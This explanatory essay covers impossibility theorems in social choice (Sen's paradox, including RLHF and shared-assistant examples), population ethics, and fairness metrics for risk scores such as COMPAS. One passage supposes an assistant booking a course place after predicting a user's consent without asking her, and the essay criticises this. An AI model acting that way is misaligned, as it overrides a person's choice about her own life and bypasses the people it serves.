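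Sen proposed a gentler version in 1976, in which people decide for themselves which of their preferences should count. In Suzumura's reconstruction, a liberal is someone who presses only those preferences that fit a ranking that respects everyone's rights. In the book example, that ranking is "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last. If Lewd is a liberal, Lewd still wants Prude to read the book but does not ask for that preference to count. The preference for "Prude reads it" over "Lewd reads it" is then no longer unanimous among the preferences that count, so Lewd reads the book.

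One liberal is enough in a society of any size, because a preference is no longer unanimous once one person withholds theirs. The rights must also be consistent with one another, which rules out the ones that Ada and Ben had. This reply is the most appealing, because nobody has to judge anyone else's motives. But it doesn't work in a society without a liberal, and nothing in Sen's description of Prude and Lewd suggests that either is one.

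One can also avoid the paradox by assuming that people are tolerant enough not to have such preferences. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* examines a version of the paradox for Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom and argues that this kind of solution is harder to use there. On Pettit's account, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so being left alone only because the neighbors are tolerant is not enough.

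### Two raters and three political statements

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the paper's example, two raters compare three statements a language model might make about a political party: that the party is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that it has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

| | First | Second | Third |
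|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Complicated | Fascist | Not fascist |
| Rater B | Not fascist | Complicated | Fascist |

Mishra argues that respecting individual rights means letting rater B decide between "complicated" and "fascist", and between "not fascist" and "complicated". B's choices rank "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" third. Mishra concludes that this ranking conflicts with unanimity, but the only preference the raters share is for "complicated" over "fascist", which the ranking respects. The ranking also contains no cycle. The example doesn't satisfy minimal liberty, because only rater B has any rights. Letting rater A decide between "complicated" and "fascist" would not change the ranking, because A also prefers "complicated".

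The same two rankings do produce Sen's cycle if the rights are assigned differently, with rater A deciding between "fascist" and "not fascist" and rater B deciding between "not fascist" and "complicated". A's right puts "fascist" above "not fascist", B's right puts "not fascist" above "complicated", and unanimity puts "complicated" above "fascist".

This repair works only if each pair is a private matter for the rater who decides it. By Mishra's own definition, a protected pair of options differs only in features private to one person, as with Sen's walls. But what a widely used model tells people about a political party is not private to any rater, because it reaches everyone who asks.

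Mishra's more promising example is a student who would prefer not to encounter racist language from a classroom assistant. What a student reads on their own screen is plausibly a personal matter. But the example works only if the assistant can treat students differently. If the developer trains one model that gives every student the same answers, no two options differ only in what one student sees, so there is no personal choice for minimal liberty to protect.

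### One user's choices and the same user's good

Developers often want an AI assistant both to respect its user's choices and to promote the user's welfare. These aims can conflict, for example when a user asks for help with a crash diet or wants to send an angry letter of resignation at two in the morning. This conflict has a different structure from Sen's paradox, although both set liberty against welfare. With only one person, unanimity and letting that person decide both mean following that person's preferences, so Sen's two conditions cannot conflict.

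The conflict is instead about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. John Stuart Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them. The economist John Harsanyi, as Chang recounts, allowed some interference by distinguishing the preferences people show in their behavior from their true preferences. These are the preferences they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. An assistant that followed Mill would draft the letter, while one that followed Harsanyi might first suggest waiting until morning.

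Both policies are consistent, as are many in between, such as warning the user when the stakes are high and then doing as they ask. Developers may find it hard to choose among them, but no theorem prevents them from adopting a consistent one. Treating the user tonight and the same user next year as two rights-holders would reproduce Sen's theorem only if each had a private matter to decide and could also care about the other's.

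An assistant that serves several people can meet the real paradox. Suppose Priya and Tom share an assistant at work, and it can book the one free place on a course in public speaking. Priya doesn't want to go, but would rather go herself than have Tom come back even more talkative. Tom would like to go, but thinks that Priya needs it more. They have the rankings of Prude and Lewd:

| | First | Second | Third |
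|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Nobody goes | Priya goes | Tom goes |
| Tom | Priya goes | Tom goes | Nobody goes |

If the developers have told the assistant to let people decide about their own training, and never to choose an outcome when everyone prefers another available one, it cannot follow both instructions in this case. If it books Tom, it chooses an outcome that both of them like less than booking Priya. Booking Priya overrides her choice about her own time, and booking nobody overrides Tom's choice about his.

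The assistant could ask them, and they might agree. The danger is that a capable assistant could instead predict that both would prefer Priya to go, treat her right as waived, and book the place. It would then be applying Gibbard's rule without anyone's consent. When people can still be asked, a predicted agreement is a poor reason to override someone's choice about their own life.

The paradox should be rarer in larger groups, because unanimity applies only when everyone has the same strict preference between two options. Among the millions of users of a public chatbot, somebody will nearly always disagree. Preferences about other people's lives are still a problem there, because a paid annotator who compares two responses to a stranger's question is mostly judging what someone else should receive. Developers who wanted to follow Dworkin and count only personal preferences would have to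 discard much of that data or ask users which responses they want for themselves.

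## Why no ranking of populations satisfies every strong intuition

Arrow's and Sen's theorems concern a fixed group of people who want different things. In population ethics, the conflict arises among one person's own judgments about populations of different sizes, even if that person knows exactly how good each life is for whoever lives it.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

The later theorems grew out of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, an argument about three possible populations. In the version below, a life at welfare level 0 is neutral for the person who lives it, lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living, and a life at level 100 is excellent.

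| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A-plus | 1,000 at 101 and 99,000 at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Z | 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

Many people find the following judgments plausible:

- A-plus is no worse than A. The first 1,000 people are all slightly better off, and the other 99,000 have lives worth living.
- Z is better than A-plus. It has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality.
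- A is better than Z. A thousand excellent lives are better than a large crowd of lives that are barely worth living.

These judgments can't all be true. If A is better than Z and Z is better than A-plus, then by transitivity A is better than A-plus, which contradicts the first judgment.

However large and happy A is, the same two steps lead to a population Z that A is not better than. Unless some of these populations are incomparable, the Repugnant Conclusion follows: for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

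In Parfit's original version, the first 1,000 people stay at 100, so the argument relies on the Mere Addition Principle, the principle that adding lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes an outcome worse. Raising the first 1,000 people to 101 makes the first judgment only slightly harder to reject. Anyone who thinks that adding 99,000 drab lives makes the world worse can also think that this outweighs a one-point gain for each of the 1,000.

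Spears and Budolfson report in *Repugnant conclusions* that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that any plausible ranking implies the Repugnant Conclusion or violates one of two conditions, Mere Addition and Non-Antiegalitarianism. Under Non-Antiegalitarianism, which Rocché sets out in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, a population is better than another of the same size if it has both higher average welfare and more equality. In *Mere addition and the two trilemmas of population ethics*, Carlson (1998) credits Ng with first stating this choice explicitly.

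Someone might doubt either condition, holding that A-plus is worse than A because it is so unequal, or that Z is worse than A-plus because it lacks the best things in life.

### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

Arrhenius has published six impossibility theorems that replace such conditions with weaker ones. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, presents the sixth and describes its conditions as more compelling than those of any other theorem in the literature. No population axiology satisfies all five:

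- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: lifting enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives can make up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off that person is.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
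- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those terrible lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whatever population already exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

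Weak Quality Addition rules out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, those terrible lives together with enough lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this conclusion. A thousand people at welfare level 100 have a total of 100,000, but a thousand people at -100 and 70,000 at 3 have a total of 110,000.

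Weak Non-Sadism compares adding good lives with adding terrible ones, rather than with adding nobody, as Ng's Mere Addition does. Many people who doubt that extra drab lives are harmless can therefore still accept Weak Non-Sadism. Under Ng's other condition, the more equal population is better however small its advantage in average welfare, while Non-Elitism requires only that some number of gains can make up for a slight loss.

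Ng's theorem also assumes that a good theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, as does the theorem in Arrhenius's 2000 article. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, so neither theorem rules out their views. Arrhenius's fourth theorem, from his doctoral thesis of the same year, already used four of the five conditions in his sixth. Its remaining condition compared adding excellent lives with adding lives barely worth living. The sixth theorem instead compares adding excellent lives with adding a mix of terrible lives and lives barely worth living. A person could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still insist on this condition, for example because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

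### The proof as a chain of populations

The proof uses a chain of populations in which each is at least as good as the one before, and the last is better than the first when it should not be. The chain below adapts the short proofs in Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Any other numbers that met the conditions would also work.

Suppose that ten terrible lives are enough for both Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition, and that a terrible life is 100 slight steps below level 3. Suppose also that lifting ten people from level 3 to an excellent life at level 100 makes up for one person falling one slight step. Then lifting 10,000 people (10 people falling × 100 steps each × 10 people lifted per step) makes up for ten others falling from level 3 to a terrible life.

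| Population | Excellent (100) | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Terrible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10,010 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 30,000 | – | – | – | 10 |
| 3 | 30,000 | – | – | K | – |
| 4 | – | – | 30,000 + K | – | – |
| 5 | – | 30,000 + K | – | – | – |
| 6 | 10,000 | 19,990 + K | – | – | 10 |

- From 1 to 2, ten people fall from level 3 to terrible lives and 10,000 rise to excellent ones. General Non-Extreme Priority, applied 1,000 times, makes this at least as good.
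- From 2 to 3, K lives at level 1 replace the ten terrible lives. This is at least as good by Weak Non-Sadism.
- From 3 to 4, the people with excellent lives fall to level 2 and the K people rise to it. Non-Elitism allows this one level at a time: everyone at the top moves down a level, and enough people from level 1 join them there. Even if one newcomer per person were enough, the group at the top would double at each of the 98 steps, which brings K to about 10 to the power 34.
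- From 4 to 5, everyone moves up from level 2 to level 3, which is strictly better by Egalitarian Dominance.
- From 5 to 6, ten people fall to terrible lives and 10,000 rise to excellent ones, by the same reasoning as in the first step.

So population 6 is better than population 1. Both contain 10,000 excellent lives and 10,010 lives at level 3. Population 1 adds another 10,000 excellent lives, while population 6 adds ten terrible lives and a vast number at level 3. If 10,000 excellent lives are enough for Weak Quality Addition to apply here, population 1 is at least as good as population 6, which contradicts the first ranking.

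Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. In the 2011 version of Weak Quality Addition, the number of terrible lives could depend on the population that already exists. But the proof has to set that number first, because the existing population includes the 10,000 people whose excellent lives make up for the ten terrible ones. The wording above includes the correction, which makes the condition slightly stronger but hardly less plausible.

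The theorem doesn't require a complete ranking, so its conditions conflict even if some populations are incomparable. It also holds when we have complete information about welfare, including precise comparisons between people, whereas Arrow's conditions exclude such information.

The proof does use transitivity, which Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned. Without it, one could accept every step of the chain and still rank population 1 above population 6. But Arrhenius points out that one can restate the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The contradiction then becomes a moral dilemma in which every available action is wrong. In *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, Stewart reaches a similar result for the Mere Addition Paradox. Stewart drops the ranking and assumes only that choices are path independent,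 meaning roughly that the final choice does not depend on how one divides the options into smaller sets along the way. Arrow had used much the same idea to defend a collective ordering.

### Can slight steps link any two lives?

Several steps in the chain cross a wide gap in welfare through many slight changes. Arrhenius assumes that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two. He argues that this assumption is harmless because, if there were always another level in between, we could select finely spaced levels and apply the proof to those.

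That argument deals with welfare levels that are too close together, but the proof also fails if two levels are too far apart to be linked by a finite sequence of slight differences. The assumption that no two levels are this far apart is now known as Finite Fine-Grainedness. Thomas (2018), in *Some possibilities in population axiology*, and later Erik Carlson drew attention to what follows if this assumption is false. Thornley sets out the resulting escape from the impossibility in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*.

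The motivation comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, or the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but lives as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to improve the oyster's life by the same small amount. Yet many people would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived.

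A lexical view can explain this choice. It describes a life by two numbers, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure. It ranks lives by their higher goods and uses lower goods only to break ties, just as the second letters of two words affect their alphabetical order only when the first letters match. If Haydn's life is (1, 0), it ranks above an oyster's life of (0, 1,000,000). Lexical Totalism applies the same method to populations by adding up each kind of good separately.

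Lexical Totalism satisfies all five conditions. Suppose that excellent lives are (1, 0), terrible lives are (-1, 0), and levels 1 to 3 are (0, 1) to (0, 3). The total of higher goods in the six populations is 20,000, 29,990, 30,000, 0, 0 and 9,990. The value falls only between populations 3 and 4, where 30,000 people lose their higher goods and the others gain only lower ones. Non-Elitism does not require this step, because it covers only slight losses, and on this view losing all one's higher goods is never slight. Population 1 is also better than population 6, as Weak Quality Addition requires.

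Its weakness is that love, autonomy and other likely higher goods seem to come in degrees. Thornley describes two replies. Jacob Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, rather than how meaningful it is. James Griffin and Carlson suggest that a very good life may need several goods together, such as love, knowledge and autonomy, so that a life missing just one is markedly worse.

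Pain makes these replies harder to accept. We can make one second of a life slightly more painful, or add one more second to it, and enough such changes will turn an excellent life into a very long life of torture. If each change affects welfare only slightly, then welfare can fall from very high to very low in slight steps. Carlson answers that a little extra pain might sometimes cause a large drop in welfare, for instance by making friendship impossible. But pain that is almost bad enough to destroy a friendship would surely have spoiled most of it already.

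Lexical Totalism also has a harsh consequence for bad lives. Lives that contain only pain can be arranged in a series from decades of agony to a moment of mild discomfort, each slightly shorter or milder than the one before. If the agony counts as a loss of higher goods and the discomfort does not, then somewhere in the series one life is worse than any number of lives of the next kind, although the two kinds are almost the same.

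### Thornley's theorems about risk

Thornley accepts that lexical views escape Arrhenius's theorems, but argues that the escape fails once we consider risk. Nobody can be certain which population their choice will produce. A minister who makes childcare cheaper, for example, cannot know how many children people will have as a result. In practice, we therefore need to rank prospects, which are actions that might lead to various populations with various probabilities.

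Thornley therefore replaces the slight loss in Non-Elitism with a slightly increased risk of a loss. Under the new condition, Risky Non-Elitism, some fixed increase in risk, however tiny, is acceptable if enough worse-off people gain. The loss itself may be large, such as the loss of a person's autonomy, as long as the increase in risk is small enough. Thornley changes General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way.

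Together with transitivity, these conditions imply the original ones, even across a gap that no series of slight steps can cross. Suppose an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 that one person loses their autonomy is acceptable if 50 worse-off people gain. Each such trade adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk, so after 1,000 trades the loss is certain and 50,000 people have gained. Each prospect is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last is at least as good as the first. Arrhenius's chain then works as before. Thornley shows that the same method repairs the other five theorems.

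To escape, a lexical view has to reject one of the risky conditions. If the view ranks prospects by expected value, even the smallest risk to someone's higher goods outweighs any amount of lower goods for any number of people. Thornley considers an increase in risk of 10 to the power -100. A coin with that probability of landing heads, flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would still have a chance of less than 10 to the power -73 of having landed heads even once. It is hard to believe that we should avoid such a risk to one person rather than improve billions of lives.

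Defenders of the lexical view cannot satisfy this condition by treating tiny probabilities as zero, because the condition covers every fixed increase in risk, whatever the risk was before. If risks below some threshold count as zero, one of the small increases will take the risk across the threshold, and no gain in lower goods could then make up for that increase. The lexical view is still consistent, but it no longer has the advantage of satisfying every compelling condition.

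### The additive impossibility result

People who reject the Mere Addition Principle have another objection to Arrhenius's theorem, because they might also reject Weak Non-Sadism, even though it seems safe because it compares good lives with terrible ones. Populations 2 and 3 both have the same 30,000 excellent lives. Population 2 also has ten terrible lives, while population 3 has about 10 to the power 34 lives that are barely worth living. Someone who thinks that adding lives barely worth living can ruin an excellent world might well prefer population 2, which violates Weak Non-Sadism.

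The philosopher Tomi Francis has proved a theorem that meets this objection, the Additive Impossibility Result. It appears in *Repugnance without Mere Addition*, which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists as forthcoming in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*. Francis assumes Finite Fine-Grainedness and versions of Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, and replaces transitivity with the weaker requirement that the ranking contains no cycles. The other two conditions are:

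- Some population of terrible lives is worse, by itself, than any population made up only of good lives. Unlike Weak Non-Sadism, this doesn't involve adding lives to an existing population, so even someone who rejects Mere Addition can accept it.
- Whatever population already exists, adding a certain number of excellent lives is better than adding a certain number of terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living.

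The proof uses a cycle of four populations. The first is an enormous crowd at welfare level 2, including a large group called B and ten other people.

1. Everyone is at level 2.
2. B and the ten fall to terrible lives, and everyone else rises to level 3. This is better if the crowd is large enough, because together the two conditions about trade-offs imply that small gains to enough people can outweigh large losses to a fixed number.
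3. B's lives are still terrible, but a smaller group with excellent lives replaces everyone else. This is better by the condition about adding excellent lives.
4. The people with excellent lives fall to a level just above B's, and B rises slightly to join them. This is better by Non-Elitism if B is large enough.

Everyone in population 4 has a terrible life and everyone in population 1 has a good one, so population 1 is better than population 4. The ranking therefore contains a cycle.

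Average utilitarianism avoids the cycle by giving up the condition about adding excellent lives. If a billion people are at level -100, adding a million people at level 100 raises the average only to about -99.8, while adding a trillion people at level 3 raises it to about 2.9. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the trillion drab lives higher. Although it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when we compare whole populations, it implies a version of it when we add people to a miserable population.

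Critical-level views give up the other condition. They count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 5, a life at 3 counts as -2 and a life at -100 counts as -105. A thousand lives at 3, all worth living, then total -2,000, which is worse than the total of -1,050 for ten terrible lives at -100. This seems very hard to accept, and Francis regards it as a decisive reason to reject such views. Francis would rather give up the condition about adding excellent lives and accept a form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

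### Do the theorems undermine moral intuition?

Arrhenius raises the worry that if at least one of the five conditions is false although each seems compelling, perhaps we shouldn't trust moral intuitions at all. He suggests that we may have to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) argues that the theorems do not support such general skepticism.

Moberger compares an inconsistency in arithmetic with one in predictions about a lottery. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 were inconsistent, we would lose confidence in arithmetic as a whole. But in a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, we can be almost certain of each ticket that it will lose, although these predictions can't all be true. The inconsistency gives us no reason to think that we are bad at predicting which tickets will lose. So a set of beliefs can be inconsistent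 even though nearly all of them are true and we are right to be confident in each.

The lottery is more reassuring than Arrhenius's theorem, since one false condition in five is a much higher error rate than one false prediction in a trillion. But the five conditions need not be equally secure. Egalitarian Dominance applies only to two populations of the same size where everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, while Weak Quality Addition applies to any number of lives, including numbers too large to imagine. If our intuitions are wrong about one of these two conditions, it is more likely to be Weak Quality Addition, and that would give us little reason to distrust our judgments about ordinary cases.

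## Why fairness criteria for risk scores conflict

The conflict between fairness criteria can arise among only a few thousand people, whereas Arrhenius's proof uses populations larger than any that will ever exist. The conflict became famous through the records of defendants in one Florida county.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* argued that COMPAS risk scores were biased against Black defendants. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but some judges elsewhere saw them at sentencing. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower, agreed to a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated him a high risk for violent crime, overturned the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. After an appeal hearing, the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months,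 which he would probably have given without the score.

The statistical case was based on the counts below, from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Flagged" means a score of 5 or more out of 10, and "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
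| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had reoffended, then compared how COMPAS had rated them. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Both differences favored white defendants.

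Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, argued that the right measure to compare across races was the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other researchers replied that COMPAS was well calibrated, since defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race.

All these percentages come from the same records. As Raghavan (2024) observes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, the two sides largely agreed on the data but disagreed about how to measure bias. Raising the cutoff for a flag, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low, does not remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

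### The identity behind the dispute

Chouldechova proved that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. The proof uses an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

- pN people have the outcome. The tool misses a share FNR of them, so it makes pN × (1 - FNR) correct flags.
- A share PPV of all flags are correct and the rest are false, so there are (1 - PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one.
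- Multiplying these gives the number of false flags. Dividing by the (1 - p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 - p)] × [(1 - PPV)/PPV] × (1 - FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them, and it differs whenever the base rates do. Suppose that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in one group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in the other. Counting people gives the same answer:

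| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of these) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (80% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Falsely flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A tool can avoid the conflict if the groups have equal base rates, or if it never flags anyone who doesn't have the outcome, in which case PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. It can also avoid the conflict by never flagging anyone who does have the outcome, but then it would be useless.

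The identity also implies that most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County comes from the difference in base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Among defendants of every race in ProPublica's data, PPV was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If COMPAS had achieved these figures for both groups, its false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, compared with the actual 45% and 23%.

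The identity made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but Northpointe could have distributed the errors differently. With equal PPVs, equal false positive rates would have required COMPAS to flag white reoffenders about 1.6 times as often as Black reoffenders. It actually flagged 52% of white reoffenders and 72% of Black reoffenders.

Unequal error rates matter most when a flag brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants one sentence and everyone else a shorter one. If the sentences were two years and one year, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants.

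Conversely, equal error rates can lead to unequal predictive values. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, imagine 1,000 women on parole, half of whom fail, and a tool that misclassifies 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. For men, they double the number who fail and change nothing else. The error rates stay at 40%, but the share of failure predictions that are wrong drops from 40% to 25%, and the share of success predictions that are wrong rises from 40% to 57%. A parole board that released people predicted to succeed would therefore see a larger share of the men fail than of the women.

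Something similar happened by accident in ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The base rates of 51% and 39% are probably both too high.

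### The theorem for scores

A flag discards much of what a score contains. A defendant with a score of 5 and one with a score of 10 both count as flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore state their theorem for scores that estimate a probability. They ask for three things:

- Calibration within groups: among people given score s, the share with the outcome is s in every group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
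- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal error rates from yes-or-no flags to scores. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs only averages. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, we have:

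- 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, so x + y = 1
- 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, so 4x + y = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. Any two different base rates lead to the same result. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and allow other scores. For example, assigning everyone the base rate satisfies all three conditions but gives a judge no information about any particular defendant.

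COMPAS's predictions were far from perfect. Raghavan cites Northpointe's own analysis, in which the tool had an AUC of about 0.7. This means that when a randomly chosen person who reoffended is compared with a randomly chosen person who did not, the reoffender has the higher score about 70% of the time.

Calibration can be weakened a good deal without removing the conflict. A later theorem by Rush Stewart and three colleagues allows each group's average score to differ from its base rate, as long as the difference is the same in both groups. This adds the same number to the right-hand side of each original equation. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels that number and gives y - x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x must again be 0 and y must be 1.

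The argument depends on there being only two outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the conflict need not carry over to predictions of a quantity, such as income, and gives conditions under which it does and does not. In an extreme case where the conflict disappears, one class always gets exam marks between 40 and 50, another always gets marks between 80 and 90, and a score predicts each class's average for everyone in it. The score is calibrated but far from perfect. It also treats students with the same mark alike, because they are always in the same class.

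### Conflicts between each pair of criteria

Employers and universities often want something that neither side in the COMPAS dispute asked for, which is to select the same share of each group. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, set out how this relates to the other criteria. They use three general conditions:

- Independence, also called statistical parity: the score has the same distribution in both groups. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates.
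- Separation: the score has the same distribution in both groups among people with the outcome, and also among people without it. For a yes-or-no decision, this is error-rate equality.
- Sufficiency: among people with the same score, the share with the outcome is the same in both groups. Calibration within groups also requires this share to equal the score.

When base rates differ, every pair of these conditions conflicts:

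| Pair | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect prediction |
| Independence and separation | Only a score unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing |

The conflict between separation and sufficiency follows from the equations above. Independence and separation also conflict. If two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, a tool that flags 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it will flag 400 + 100 = 500 people in the first group and 160 + 160 = 320 in the second. A tool with the same error rates in both groups can flag equal numbers only if it flags people with and without the outcome at the same rate, in which case a flag carries no information about the outcome.

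Suppose the tool satisfies independence by flagging 400 people in each group. Suppose it also satisfies sufficiency, so that the share of flagged people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and so is the share of unflagged people with the outcome. Then the total number of people with the outcome must be the same in both groups. But it is 500 in one and 200 in the other, so the tool cannot satisfy both criteria.

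These results also limit attempts to fix the data before anyone builds a model. Some researchers try to learn features that contain no information about a person's group, so that any model trained on them will be fair. Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ, features that satisfy both independence and separation cannot help predict the outcome. Features that satisfy both only approximately can still be useful.

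*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) recommends checking whether base rates differ before imposing statistical parity. This advice is sensible but can be hard to follow. Statistical parity is popular partly because auditors can check it without knowing anyone's true outcome, but they need those outcomes to calculate base rates.

### The Pokémon theorem

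Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria, however well chosen, can certify that a model is fair.

A typical criterion in their theorem takes some function of a person's data and requires its average to be the same in both groups. Equal selection rates have this form, with a function that is 1 for people the model selects and 0 for everyone else. Here is a small example with eight people in each group, showing how many have each number of prior arrests:

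| Prior arrests | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Group B | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| A minus B | -1 | 4 | -6 | 4 | -1 |

Suppose a checklist requires the groups to have the same average number of arrests, the same average square of that number and the same average cube. Both groups pass, because each has totals of 16, 40 and 112. But the groups still differ, since only group B includes someone who has never been arrested.

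We can use the bottom row to find a criterion that the groups fail. A criterion assigns a value to each number of arrests. The gap between the groups' totals is the sum of each value multiplied by the entry below it in the bottom row. For the number of arrests itself, this gives 0 + 4 - 12 + 12 - 4 = 0. In geometric terms, the criterion is at a right angle to the bottom row. If we use the bottom row itself as the criterion, the gap is 1 + 16 + 36 + 16 + 1 = 70. A sum of squares is zero only if every entry is zero, so the groups fail a criterion built this way whenever they differ at all.

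The general proof applies the same argument to data that can take infinitely many values. Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, so that different distributions have different vectors. The difference between the two groups' vectors corresponds to the bottom row. If the groups pass every criterion on the list, this difference is at a right angle to each criterion. Because the difference is not zero, it provides another criterion that the groups fail.

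They also show that for any finite list of criteria, groups can meet every criterion on the list and still differ. A list of m criteria gives m equations, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 adds one more. If we divide the possible data into m + 2 parts and adjust how common each part is in one group, we have m + 2 unknowns and only m + 1 equations, so some adjustment satisfies them all.

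This argument works only if the number of possible values is unlimited. If there were only five possible numbers of arrests, any fourth criterion that did not follow from the first three would have revealed the difference between groups A and B.

### Is every difference between groups unfair?

The theorem proves that a finite list of averages cannot establish that two groups have identical data. Concluding that the list cannot establish fairness requires treating any remaining difference as potentially unfair, but many differences are not unfair. Suppose a bank approves every loan applicant, and applicants in one group are taller on average. The groups fail the criterion of equal average height, but the bank has treated everyone the same. Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the use case.

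The theorem is more relevant when applied to what a model does to people, but it often imposes no limit there. A yes-or-no decision has only two possible values, so equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates are enough to certify separation. COMPAS has ten possible scores, so nine comparisons can certify independence and eighteen can certify separation. A finite list of such comparisons is insufficient only when a score has infinitely many possible values.

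Smola and Smola also call their theorem the source of the classical impossibility results, because certifying any two of the three conditions in full leads to the conflicts in the table above. This claim seems too strong, because the theorem holds even when base rates are equal and the criteria on the list are compatible, and Kleinberg and colleagues' proof needs only a few averages and no infinite list.

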